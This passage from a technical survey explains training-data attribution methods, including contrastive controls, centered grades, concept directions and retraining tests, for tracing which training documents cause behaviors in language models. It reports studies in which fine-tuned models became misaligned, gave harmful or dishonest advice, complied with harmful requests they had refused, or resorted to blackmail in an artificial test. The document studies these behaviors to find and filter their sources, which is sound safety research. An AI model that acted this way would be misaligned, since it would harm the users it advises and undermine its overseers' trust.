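where $\operatorname{rank}_j(z)$ is the document's place in the ranking for prompt $j$, and the bracket counts 1 if the document is on the list and 0 if not. With 50 prompts, lists of 100 documents and a corpus of a million, the average count is 0.005, so a document on ten lists is far from typical. The check needs a separate score for every prompt.

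A high average for a document that appears in few top-ten lists suggests a surface match, because a few very large scores probably account for the average. A high count is harder to interpret, because a document that recurs may be about the prompts' theme, as the page of arithmetic exercises in Ruis and colleagues' top-ten lists plainly was. A document that helps a little with every prompt may miss every top ten and still have one of the highest averages. Repeating the count with longer lists, such as the top 1% of the corpus, can help catch such documents.

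The other check is to find the document's rank on control prompts. The researcher averages the gradients of the controls, scores all the documents again and compares the two rankings. This takes only one more multiplication by the inverse Hessian. Ranks are safer to compare than raw scores, because the two averaged gradients will usually differ in length. There should be about as many controls as behavior prompts. With only five controls, surface matches could push a generic document down the control ranking and make it look specific to the behavior.

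The example with three documents shows why both checks are useful. Document L matched the wording of one prompt, T was about the behavior and G was ordinary fluent text. If we keep the top two documents for each of the ten prompts, G is on all ten lists, T on nine and L on one. This count separates L from the other two but barely distinguishes T from G. The controls do distinguish them, because G ranks first there while T and L both score zero.

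Different controls detect different kinds of generic document. If the behavior prompts ask for advice in JSON, one set of controls could ask for harmless advice in JSON, and another could ask unrelated questions with answers in ordinary prose. We would then expect roughly these patterns:

| Document | Single-prompt lists that contain it | Rank on controls in the same format | Rank on unrelated prompts in other formats |
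|---|---|---|---|
| Surface match | Few | Low | Low |
| Thematic document | Many | Low | Low |
| Format match | Many | High | Low |
| Document with large effects on everything | Many | High | High |

A thematic document will not always fit its row. For example, a long discussion of how to deceive customers might strongly influence harmful business advice and also have some effect on harmless business advice, because both use much of the same knowledge. Its high rank on the controls would show that it is not specific to the behavior, but it could still be relevant. If most of the corpus supports the behavior, neither check will single out a small group of documents, because few will recur across the lists and many will have nearly the same average.

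## How can a measurement keep the theme and drop the generic documents?

Ranking documents on control prompts identifies generic documents after the researcher has scored everything. The same comparison can go into the measurement function itself, so that a document with equal effects on the behavior prompts and the controls scores zero. The simplest contrastive measurement is the mean over $m$ behavior prompts minus the mean over $n$ controls. If the controls have the same format but not the behavior, its gradient is

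$$\nabla f=b+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}r_k-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r'_j$$

where $b$ is the part shared through the behavior, and $r_k$ and $r'_j$ are the parts peculiar to each behavior prompt and each control. General English and the format cancel, while $b$ keeps its full size.

The parts peculiar to individual prompts remain in both sets, and only averaging shrinks them. Suppose each prompt's peculiar part has a squared length of 1. With 100 behavior prompts and 100 controls, the leftover noise has an expected squared length of 0.02. With 100 behavior prompts and ten controls, it is 0.11, eleven times the noise in the behavior average alone, so a small control set can do more harm than good.

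### Subtracting the gradient of non-toxic text

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used this subtraction in *IF-GUIDE* to find the training text that makes small language models produce toxic replies, such as insults and threats. They took their queries from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of prompts paired with completions, and used a classifier to pick out the toxic completions.

The researchers first tried a plain average over the toxic queries. They trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text, removed the examples with the highest average influence and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the data reduced toxicity by 33%, but the model also became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

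The high-ranking documents often contained common, harmless tokens such as punctuation and the word "the". Nearly every query contains such tokens, so a document full of them matches all the queries a little, and averaging preserves those small matches. In conference slides, Coalson and colleagues describe the problem as a tendency to flag common but non-toxic samples.

To correct this, they computed a second mean gradient over non-toxic queries from the same benchmark and subtracted it:

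$$I_\Delta(z)=-\big(\bar g_{\text{tox}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}}\big)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Each $\bar g$ is the mean gradient of the log-probability of the completions. (The paper's version of this equation omits the minus sign that its general definition includes.) A positive score means that extra weight on the document would raise the log-probability of toxic completions more than that of non-toxic ones. The subtraction adds almost no computation, because it happens once, before the multiplication by the inverse Hessian.

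The finished method also scores each token separately, so that one insult in a long article can stand out. It ranks documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contain and how high those scores are. It then selects about 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbors of the high-scoring ones, and trains the model to make the selected tokens less likely.

An appendix reports tests that vary the settings one at a time for a model with 410 million parameters. The measure is the share of prompts with at least one toxic reply out of 25, which was 58% for the untreated model.

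| Setting | Values tried | Prompts with a toxic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens selected | 0.5% / 2.5% | 28% / 6% |
| Neighbors on each side | 0 / 1 / 2 | 43% / 9% / 45% |
| Treatment of selected tokens | Ignored / penalized | 26% / 9% |
| Percentile that counts as high | 95th / 99th / 99.5th | 18% / 8% / 15% |
| Number of queries, half of them toxic | 1,000 / 10,000 | 19% / within 2 points of the full set |

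None of these tests leaves out the subtraction, so they don't show how much it contributed. The nearest comparison is indirect. When Coalson and colleagues ignored the selected 2% of tokens during training, the share of prompts with a toxic reply fell by more than half. Removing 50% of the data based on the plain average achieved less. The new selection is evidently much more precise, but the two experiments used different models, and the scoring of single tokens, the neighbors and the document ranking could all have helped.

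Subtraction alone seems not to have been enough. In the paper's preliminary experiments, selecting the tokens with the highest subtracted scores was ineffective until the researchers added the other selection steps. Some irrelevant documents also remained, including ones that mostly repeat the same tokens. Such documents can have very large gradients, and subtraction cancels their scores only if they affect both sets of queries equally.

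### Comparing replies to the same question

Toxic and non-toxic web text can differ in subject as well as in toxicity. If the toxic completions mention politicians more often, political vocabulary remains after the subtraction. A harmless reply to the same question is a closer control, and Paulo and colleagues built their measurement from such replies.

The ten replies to each of their 44 questions came from a model that they had fine-tuned on bad advice. Another language model graded how well each reply agreed with human values, from 0 to 9. The weight on a reply's gradient is the difference between its grade and the mean grade for that question. With the sign chosen so that harmful replies get positive weights, the query gradient is

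$$\nabla f=\sum_{k=1}^{44}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(\bar s_k-s_{ki})\,\nabla\log p(y_{ki}\mid x_k)$$

where $s_{ki}$ is the grade of reply $y_{ki}$ to question $x_k$, and $\bar s_k$ is the mean grade for the question.

To see what cancels, split each reply's gradient into a part $c_k$ that all ten replies to the question have in common and a remainder $d_{ki}$. The common part comes out of the inner sum:

$$\sum_i(\bar s_k-s_{ki})(c_k+d_{ki})=c_k\sum_i(\bar s_k-s_{ki})+\sum_i(\bar s_k-s_{ki})\,d_{ki}$$

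Differences from a mean add up to zero, so the first term disappears. For example, four replies with grades 9, 8, 2 and 1 have a mean of 5 and weights of −4, −3, 3 and 4. Anything all four replies share, such as English grammar, an advisory tone or the question's subject, has a total weight of zero. Subtracting unrelated non-toxic text instead would not have removed the question's subject.

The weights also affect how much each question counts. Suppose the grader only labels replies harmful or harmless, and a fraction $p$ of $n$ replies are harmful. The inner sum then equals

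$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar g_{\text{harmful}}-\bar g_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

This is the same kind of subtraction as in IF-Guide, but done separately for each question and scaled by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of replies that are harmful. A question with five harmful replies out of ten gets a factor of 0.25, and one with a single harmful reply gets 0.09. A question with ten equally harmful replies gets zero, even though it shows the behavior most clearly, so the method works best when a model's replies to the same question vary in harmfulness.

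Using the model's own replies also helps cancel whatever nearly all of them share. No change to the parameters can make every possible reply more likely, because the probabilities must sum to one. The average gradient of fair samples from the model therefore approaches zero as the number of samples grows. Ten replies are too few to rely on this, but centering the grades removes what remains. Completions taken from a benchmark are not samples from the model, so what they share need not cancel in this way. Coalson and colleagues first tried their model's own replies, but too few were toxic, and the toxic ones were too similar.

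Centering doesn't remove features that correlate with the grade. If the harmful replies are usually shorter, shortness keeps a positive weight, and averaging over more questions strengthens it. The same goes for a confident tone, although it is less obvious whether tone is incidental or part of the behavior.

### What the centered measurement found

Most of the experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, the model gave misaligned replies about 45% of the time. Paulo and colleagues then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, repeating each test with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order.

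| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | About 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | Almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by WildGuard | No significant change |
| 20% rated least harmful by WildGuard | About 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that rates how harmful a text is without using the model under study. Its ratings were of little help here because every example was harmful advice.

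Examples with much the same format and subject could rank far apart in influence. One of the ten most influential was advice to a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the ten least influential recommended a beginner's course in project management to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Another language model rated the influential examples as somewhat more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by those ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence.

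These results are limited evidence about generic documents because the training set is uniform. If every example is career advice in fluent English, a component for advice or English raises all the scores by a similar amount and hardly changes the order. A dataset of half bad and half good advice is a better test, because the generic component can then push good advice up the list. On such a mixture, a randomly chosen piece of bad advice outranked a randomly chosen piece of good advice 91.7% of the time. Reddy and colleagues got lower figures for insecure code with their plain average, but their models and data were too different for a direct comparison. No one has published the same experiment run with and without centering.

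Using 22, 36 or all 44 questions to rank the examples made little difference. The researchers cut each ranking into ten equal parts and trained a separate model on each part, and the relation between rank and the resulting misalignment was very similar for all three rankings. Even the smallest set supplied 220 replies, so these results don't show how a single question would perform.

The choice of questions also mattered only slightly. The 44 questions fall into three groups: everyday personal advice, the model's worldview, and safety and harm. A ranking from one group still predicted misalignment on the other two, though slightly less well than on its own. This suggests that mostly the same training examples drive the behavior across quite different prompts, which is necessary for averaging to work. Every example in each of these datasets gives the same kind of advice, so the overlap may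 be smaller for a model whose bad habits come from many separate sources.

### Replacing the loss with a concept direction

Both measurements so far use the probability of particular words. Kowal and colleagues instead use a quantity from inside the model. At each layer, the model represents a text as a list of numbers called activations, and some directions in the space of these lists correspond to recognizable traits. One way to find such a direction is to take the mean activations on replies that show a trait and subtract the mean on replies that don't, so the direction itself captures the contrast between them.

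For a direction $v$ at layer $\ell$, the measurement is how far the activations on a test input $x$ point along it, and the influence score follows as before:

$$f_v(x)=v\cdot a_\ell(x)\qquad I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

This weakens one of the two causes of surface matches. For an ordinary loss, the error signal that backpropagation sends through the network depends on which word should come next. Here that signal starts as $v$, whatever the next word is. Parameters above layer $\ell$ also contribute nothing, because they don't affect the activations at that layer. In the role-play example from Grosse and colleagues, the upper third of the layers favored a document with a matching phrase.

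The test input still affects the ranking, since its words determine how each parameter changes the activations. A document that shares those words can therefore have an advantage. Although $v$ is contrastive, the method does not subtract a control gradient, so a document with an unusually large effect on the activations can still rank high for many inputs.

Kowal and colleagues illustrated the difference with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on a mixture of extreme and ordinary opinions. They asked the model how it would get revenge on someone. Its reply encouraged violence but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech.

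They compared groups of training examples rather than individual documents. They formed the groups using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. With ordinary influence functions, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With the concept direction for "evil", the top groups concerned slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic events and crime, and most of their influence came from the extreme opinions.

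The second list is closer to the trait, but it comes from one prompt and one reply. Slavery and conspiracy theories are also more typical of the extreme half of the training data than of revenge, so the list may partly reflect the method's ability to separate the two halves. The paper also reports that the top group's score was almost 2,000 times higher than under ordinary influence, but that ratio means little because one score estimates a change in log-probability and the other a change in activation.

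Kowal and colleagues got firmer evidence by retraining models. They used four training sets, each half ordinary examples and half misaligned ones. The misaligned examples were extreme opinions in one set, bad medical advice in another, insecure code in the third and mathematics with mistakes in the fourth. They ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, and had a language model rate how evil or sycophantic the retrained model was. For the Qwen model, the concept direction outperformed ordinary influence functions on the evil trait in all four sets. Training on the full insecure-code set produced an evil score of about 1%, while training on a subset selected by attribution produced scores roughly ten times as high.

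This comparison also changes more than one thing at a time. The ordinary influence functions measured the loss on harmful replies without subtracting the loss on harmless ones, so some of the concept direction's advantage may come from contrasting the two rather than from working with activations. Comparing it with centered grades on the same data would separate the two explanations.

### One reply or five

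Kowal and colleagues found little difference between the "top-1" and "top-5" versions of their experiments. In the main text, they describe these as selections of data points for the queries. According to the appendix, they ranked the fine-tuned model's replies by how strongly they showed the trait and averaged the gradients of the top $K$. So they apparently compared the gradient of the single most evil reply with the average gradient of the five most evil, not short and long lists of training documents.

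This may not mean that averaging hardly matters, because five replies are few. If the gradients of two replies have a mean cosine of 0.05, the part they share makes up 5% of one gradient's squared length and only 21% in an average of five. The five most extreme replies may also resemble each other, which would make their average less different from a single reply. Finally, half the examples in the training sets were misaligned, so even a noisy ranking can improve a filter that removes thousands of them. Averaging might still change the top ten documents completely.

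### Putting the contrast on the document side

A contrast can also compare each training document with a control of its own. Kowal and colleagues derive two fast approximations that use only activations. The first scores a training example, with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, by how far its activations point along the concept direction:

$$v\cdot a(x,y)$$

The second also has the original model write its own answer $y'$ to the same prompt, and subtracts that:

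$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

The first version can give a high score to an example that resembles what the model would have written anyway, even though training on it changes the model little. The second version removes whatever the two answers have in common. Its control is specific to each document, so it can remove a format or subject that only some of the documents share.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the first version, 142 seconds with the second and 1,170 seconds with the full concept method. The full method's time excludes computing the inverse Hessian.

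Accuracy depended on the data. For sycophancy in the Qwen model, the second version was the best method on extreme opinions and medical advice. On mathematics with mistakes, where the training data looks nothing like the evil replies under study, the first version sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. Neither version uses parameter gradients, so both can miss a document that changes the model's behavior without resembling that behavior.

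The first version did best on a dataset of real conversations between people and assistants. Training on all the English conversations raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the first version ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score. The full concept method did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest selections, though the difference was within the margin of error, and did better on selections larger than 10% of the data.

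### Shrinking what the queries share

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, puts the correction in the curvature matrix. A curvature matrix computed from training documents shrinks directions that are common in the training data. It does little about a sentence template that occurs in every query but is rare in the corpus, which is why documents matching the templates remained in their lists. TrackStar therefore mixes in a second matrix, computed from the queries:

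$$R=(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{train}}+\lambda\,R_{\text{query}}\qquad R_{\text{query}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}g_kg_k^\top$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of query $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the mixture. Multiplying by the inverse of $R$ shrinks directions in which the queries have large components, and a template that all of them use is one of these.

The matrix $R$ splits into a term for the queries' mean gradient $t$ and a term for their variation around it, so $R=A+\lambda\,tt^\top$, where $A$ contains everything except the mean term. In the simplest case, $A$ is the identity. If $\lambda$ is close to 1 and $t$ has length 3, the template's contribution to a score shrinks to about $1/(1+9)$, or a tenth, while the contribution of a fact orthogonal to the template stays the same. This suits factual queries, because they all share the template and each fact belongs to only one query.

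For a behavior the correction would backfire on single prompts, because the behavior is also something that all the queries share. On the prompt-averaged ranking it has no effect at all. The averaged query gradient is $t$ itself, and its score for a document with gradient $d$ is

$$t^\top R^{-1}d=\frac{t^\top A^{-1}d}{1+\lambda\,t^\top A^{-1}t}$$

The denominator is the same for every document, so the documents rank in the same order as they would by $A$ alone. This is also true if the method divides by the length of each document's corrected gradient.

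To keep the behavior, a researcher would have to compute $R_{\text{query}}$ from control prompts. This would shrink what general English and the format contribute to the gradients, while mostly preserving directions that only the behavior prompts share. Subtraction tries to cancel the generic part, whereas this method only reduces it by some factor, but it doesn't require the controls to have gradients of the same length as the behavior prompts. Chang and colleagues designed and tested their correction for facts, so we don't know how well this variant works for a behavior.

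### What the controls decide

Each of these methods needs a comparison, and whatever the comparison contains counts as generic from then on.

| Control | What cancels | What remains besides the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text on any subject | General English | Format, subject, tone |
| Harmless replies to other questions in the same format | General English, format | Subject, tone |
| Harmless replies to the same questions | General English, format, subject | Anything that varies with harmfulness, such as length or tone |
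| The same reply with one detail changed | Nearly everything | Very little, but the contrast covers only that detail |

Moving down the table removes more generic influence but also narrows the question. The last row corresponds to the matched sentence pairs in the grammar studies. Similar pairs are hard to make for a broad disposition, because changing one word rarely turns harmful advice into harmless advice.

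Closer controls can also remove a real cause. Betley and colleagues' models were misaligned more often when the prompt asked for JSON, so documents in that format may have helped trigger the behavior. If the controls are harmless answers in JSON, the subtraction cancels much of those documents' influence along with the effect of the brackets and field names.

The invented scores below show two ways a difference can mislead. The behavior is dishonest business advice, and the controls are honest replies to the same questions.

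| Document | Effect on dishonest replies | Effect on honest replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to sales techniques | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Essay on deceiving customers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rant against careful advisers | 0 | −3 | 3 |

The sales guide raises the probability of the dishonest replies the most, but it ranks last because it raises the probability of the honest ones almost as much. The rant ranks first only because it makes the honest replies less likely, and it has no effect on the dishonest ones. That may still matter, since a model that is less likely to give honest advice has to say something else. But a reader who sees only the difference would mistake the rant for a source of dishonest advice. Computing the two averages separately shows which of them produced a high score.

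Averaging is still necessary whichever control is used. In the example with documents L, T and G, subtracting the controls from a single prompt removed the generic document but left the surface match in first place. Centered grades have the same weakness when there is only one question. If a single harmful reply mentions a lawyer, the word "lawyer" gets that reply's full weight, and no other reply offsets it.

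The number of prompts needed seems to depend on how closely the controls match the harmful examples. IF-Guide compared unrelated toxic and non-toxic text, and with 1,000 queries it still left 19% of prompts with a toxic reply, about twice the rate with 10,000. In the bad-advice study, which paired each harmful reply with harmless replies to the same question, 220 replies did about as well as 440. Matching removes the question's subject before averaging, which leaves less for the average to remove. The two studies also differ in their models, training data and corpus size, and a ranking over a billion tokens has far more chances to include an accidental match than one over 5,900 examples.

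## Are the documents that look relevant the ones that cause the behavior?

A contrastive measurement can produce a list in which every document is plainly about the behavior, but this doesn't show that those documents caused it. A person or a language model can judge relevance by reading the top documents and comparing them with the prompts. To test for a causal effect, researchers change the training data and see whether the model changes.

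Even for simple facts, the passages that look most relevant can differ from those that most influence the model. Keyword search found more passages that state the answer, but the passages TrackStar found raised the answer's probability more. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a method that lists the training texts a model represents in much the same way as its output, and claims only that these texts are similar to the output, not that they influenced it.

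### Similar documents with little effect

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested both the relevance of training examples and their effect on OLMo 3 7B. They collected the model's answers to 1,000 prompts and ranked its fine-tuning examples separately for each answer. They had a language model rate the relevance of the top example from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). They also trained OLMo for one more step on the top-ranked examples and recorded how much the answer's probability rose.

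They compared RepSim, LoGRA and LoRIF. RepSim ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activations on them match its activations on the query. LoGRA and LoRIF are influence-function methods that store compressed gradients.

| Method | Relevance of the top example | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 2.83 | 0.144% |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546% |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986% |

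RepSim's examples looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had about a quarter as much effect. LoRIF did best on both measures, so relevance and effect can improve together.

A test with one extra training step favors gradient methods, but a gradient method also did better in a retraining test. Li and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on subsets of its data and compared the results with each method's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.34 for the best version of LoRIF, which uses gradients, and 0.01 for RepSim, which uses similarity.

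They also removed the highest-ranked training text for each of ten Wikipedia passages and retrained. Removing the top 25% raised perplexity on the passage by 13.1 on average, while removing the bottom 25% lowered it by 4.2. Both removals shortened training by the same amount, so that can't explain the difference. A high rank can therefore identify text that matters for predicting a particular passage.

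Another example shows that relevance can be hard to judge by reading. Li and colleagues looked for training examples that LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked first for many queries but RepSim did not retrieve. One contains a request for a hateful monologue set in a fictional future. The answer includes reasoning about safety and a disclaimer, then provides the monologue. This example ranked first for queries on other sensitive subjects, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a negligence case in consumer law.

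Li and colleagues suggest that the model reuses a pattern of complying with a disclaimer. If so, the example is thematic despite its different subject. But the example could also have large effects on everything, which harmless control prompts would help rule out. Retraining without it would test whether it affects the model's replies.

### A mixture with a known cause

These tests measure the probability the model assigns to a given text, which can change without changing what the model does. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work that found large influence scores alongside negligible changes in the meaning of a model's output. Rosser and Lee tested behavior directly in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

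To check their methods, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They ranked the mixture with several methods, removed the top half, retrained the model and sampled about 800 replies to eight questions. The methods included EK-FAC, a language-model judge that read each example, and a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. A fourth method scored examples by how far fine-tuning shifted their activations in the direction typical of the behavior.

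| Examples removed | Share of harmful examples caught | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.72% |
| Random half | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Top half by activation shift | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Top half by probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Top half by language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| All the harmful examples | 100% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC selected many more harmful examples than random selection did, but removing its selections reduced misalignment only slightly more than random removal did. With 800 replies per model, the sampling error on the difference between these two misalignment rates is about 1.7 percentage points, roughly the size of the difference itself.

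EK-FAC removed 191 more harmful examples than the activation method did, yet it left about twice as much misalignment, so the number removed doesn't fully determine the result. The activation method may have removed more potent examples, though the gap could also reflect differences between training runs.

It isn't clear what these figures imply for prompt-averaged rankings, because the post describes the EK-FAC scores as influence on "a set of target queries" without explaining how the researchers combined the queries or whether they subtracted controls. The activation method did use an average, since its direction is the mean shift over many prompts that bring out the behavior.

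The judge's success depends on the mix of training documents. When risky financial advice is mixed with ordinary conversation, a reader can easily tell the two apart and find the cause. In the bad-advice experiments by Paulo and colleagues, where every example was harmful, influence scores predicted the effect of removing examples better than harmfulness ratings did.

### Assistant behaviors that survive filtering

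Rosser and Lee then turned to behaviors without a known source. They started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had not yet been through supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations. They trained a small set of added parameters on 25,000 conversations, about 1% of the published fine-tuning data, and picked seven behaviors that became more common:

- using bold text and other formatting
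- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, they ranked all the conversations, removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and scored its replies to 100 questions. Except for refusal, removing the top-ranked conversations was generally no better than removing random ones, whichever ranking method they used.

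After the researchers removed the 10% of conversations ranked most influential, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. This is striking because so few conversations are relevant. Only 50, or about 0.2%, combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings", so a method only had to rank those 50 among its top 2,500 to remove them all.

Removing the conversations that the probe selected for ethical frameworks reduced that behavior, but this apparent success was misleading. The retrained model also scored like the starting model on every other behavior, so it had apparently failed to learn to act as an assistant at all.

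More surprisingly, models trained on only the coding problems in the data, or only the reasoning and science problems, also developed most of the behaviors, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. But bold text and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal did not increase.

### Taught or brought out?

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach each behavior through faint signals across all the data, so that no small group of documents matters much. Or the model may have learned an assistant persona, a set of traits that go together, before fine-tuning. Any conversation that makes the model act more like an assistant would then bring out all of those traits.

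They favor the second explanation. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 goes through mid-training, an extra stage on 100 billion tokens that include instructions and worked reasoning. When the researchers started the mid-trained model's reply with "Okay, ", a common opening for its reasoning, its scores moved towards those of the fine-tuned model. For most behaviors, adding this opening or excluding replies that did not work as assistant answers closed the gap. Noticeable gaps remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings.

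The explanation doesn't account for why filtering reduced only refusal, even though a further test suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model both to refuse and to validate feelings. When Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment on a version of OLMo 3 without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, as their explanation predicts. But the models that scored lower on the behaviors were often worse assistants too.

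The refusal results are the best evidence in these experiments that a ranking can identify documents that cause a behavior. After training on coding data alone, the model did not refuse more often. Adding the top 25% of conversations that the judge or probe had selected for refusal brought back the increase in refusals.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a related success with OLMo 2 7B. During preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, the model began to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Retraining without the data that a probe flagged significantly reduced this behavior. Both successes concern compliance with harmful requests, a fairly specific behavior that ordinary coding answers don't demonstrate.

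The result for bold text is disputed. Rosser and Lee removed the asterisks that mark bold text from the training data, but the fine-tuned model used bold as often as before. A commenter on the post reported that removing bold from the right data did reduce the model's use of it in a quick replication done with Claude's help. The commenter believed the original test had changed only the coding data, although the post describes a change to all the training data.

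The untuned model used bold in 69% of replies in the replication, compared with 29% in the original experiment, possibly because the questions differed. The commenter warned that the replication could contain subtle errors, so the result needs a more careful repeat before it counts as evidence either way.

### Why removal can miss a cause

Removing documents tests whether a model needs them. Suppose any 5,000 of the 25,000 conversations are enough to bring out the assistant persona. If a researcher removes the 2,500 top-ranked conversations, or even the top 6,250, the model still shows the behavior because more than enough remain.

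Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* argues that the usual methods of training-data attribution suit behaviors that depend on a few examples, but not behaviors that any large enough subset of the training data can produce.

The post's experiments replaced answers instead of removing them. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data, using either the original answers or answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a related model. The trained model often doubted that the year was really 2026 when it had learned from Gemini's answers, but not when it had learned from the original ones.

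In 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and OLMo's for the rest was enough to produce the confusion, and doing the reverse removed it. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, the confusion remained almost unchanged. They found the same pattern for blackmail in an artificial test scenario, using 540 prompts that involved role-play.

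A removal test alone would have suggested that the answers mentioning dates were unimportant. Google DeepMind suggests that the model can still learn the confusion from related behavior in the remaining answers. Replacing the answers about dates with OLMo's is also ambiguous evidence, because OLMo's answers may have taught the model to accept the year, which would suppress the confusion whatever its source. The opposite swap is better evidence of a cause, because Gemini's answers on a small share of prompts were enough to produce the confusion.

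Removing documents changes a model's behavior more when few documents contain the relevant information. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing documents relevant to test questions lowered average accuracy on those questions in every comparison. The drop was larger when BM25 chose the documents than when a neural search method did. Relevance can therefore help identify the documents that cause a behavior, at least for questions whose answers depend on particular texts.

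The effect of changing the same documents depends on the kind of intervention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same influence-selected examples. It cites recent studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data in language models.

### Web documents about villains

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether the documents in a thematic list could produce the behavior. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful advice and used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active. Artificially strengthening some of these features made a harmless model misaligned. The strongest feature, which responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, produced misaligned replies 62% of the time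 in Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 such features. Many of the top documents were about villains, manipulation and domination, while others were sarcastic or described ways around restrictions. The method uses no gradients, so these rankings are not influence scores. The models' training data is also secret and may not have included these documents.

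For three features, Vetter and colleagues selected 1,000 documents and had a language model write a suitable user prompt for each. They made two training sets from these pairs. In one, another language model removed leftovers from the web page but kept the content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as a starting point for a new prompt and answer. They repeated the experiment with random documents. The results for Gemma 3 at the highest learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, were:

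| Training data | Misaligned replies | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Selected documents, lightly reformatted | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Random documents | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic pairs based on selected documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% |

The synthetic pairs also caused misaligned replies in a different model. After training on pairs based on Gemma 3's documents, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave misaligned replies up to 10.83% of the time, and only 5% of its replies were incoherent.

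The comparison with random documents suggests that content matters as well as form. Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, 5.2% of replies were misaligned after training on pairs based on selected documents, compared with 2.3% for pairs based on random documents. Each model's replies came from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The failure of the reformatted documents is harder to interpret because an incoherent reply can't count as misaligned, so a model that often writes nonsense has fewer chances to show misalignment. At the lowest learning rate, with 1,000 examples, Gemma 3 gave misaligned replies 2.50% of the time after training on reformatted documents and 2.08% after training on synthetic pairs. The synthetic pairs produced more misalignment only at higher learning rates, where many replies from models trained on reformatted documents were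 incoherent.

Training on the raw documents selected for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. So documents can have the expected effect on an internal measurement without causing the behavior it represents.

The result also does not rule out a role for such documents in pretraining. A story about a villain may help a model learn what a malicious character is like, and later examples in which an assistant gives harmful advice may then connect that character to the assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it by adding or removing the stories during pretraining.

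### When the cause looks generic

Documents about villains can look like an explanation for a behavior but have little effect on it when a researcher trains a model on them. Training on coding problems alone, by contrast, brought out a liberal lean, even though a reader would dismiss coding answers as an explanation for it.

If all the replies that show the political lean depend on the assistant persona, coding answers that strengthen the persona could rank high in a prompt-averaged ranking. Subtracting ordinary assistant replies would lower the rank of these coding answers, just as controls in JSON can remove a real cause in that format. The documents left at the top might look more political but have less effect on how often the lean appears.

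Which list is better depends on the question. Coding answers may explain why fine-tuning brings out the lean, but not why the persona leans liberal instead of conservative. If the persona formed during mid-training, the documents that shaped its politics are probably in the mid-training data. A ranking of the fine-tuning data would miss them, however well the researcher chose the prompts and controls.

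The choice of causal test should follow from the question as well:

| Test | What a change in behavior would show | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train for one more step on the documents | They can push the finished model towards the behavior | Effects that build up over a full training run |
| Retrain without them | The model needed them | Causes that other documents can replace |
| Add them to other training data | They can bring out the behavior | Documents that work only together with absent ones |
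| Replace their answers | The behavior depends on those answers | Whether the old answers caused it or the new ones suppress it |

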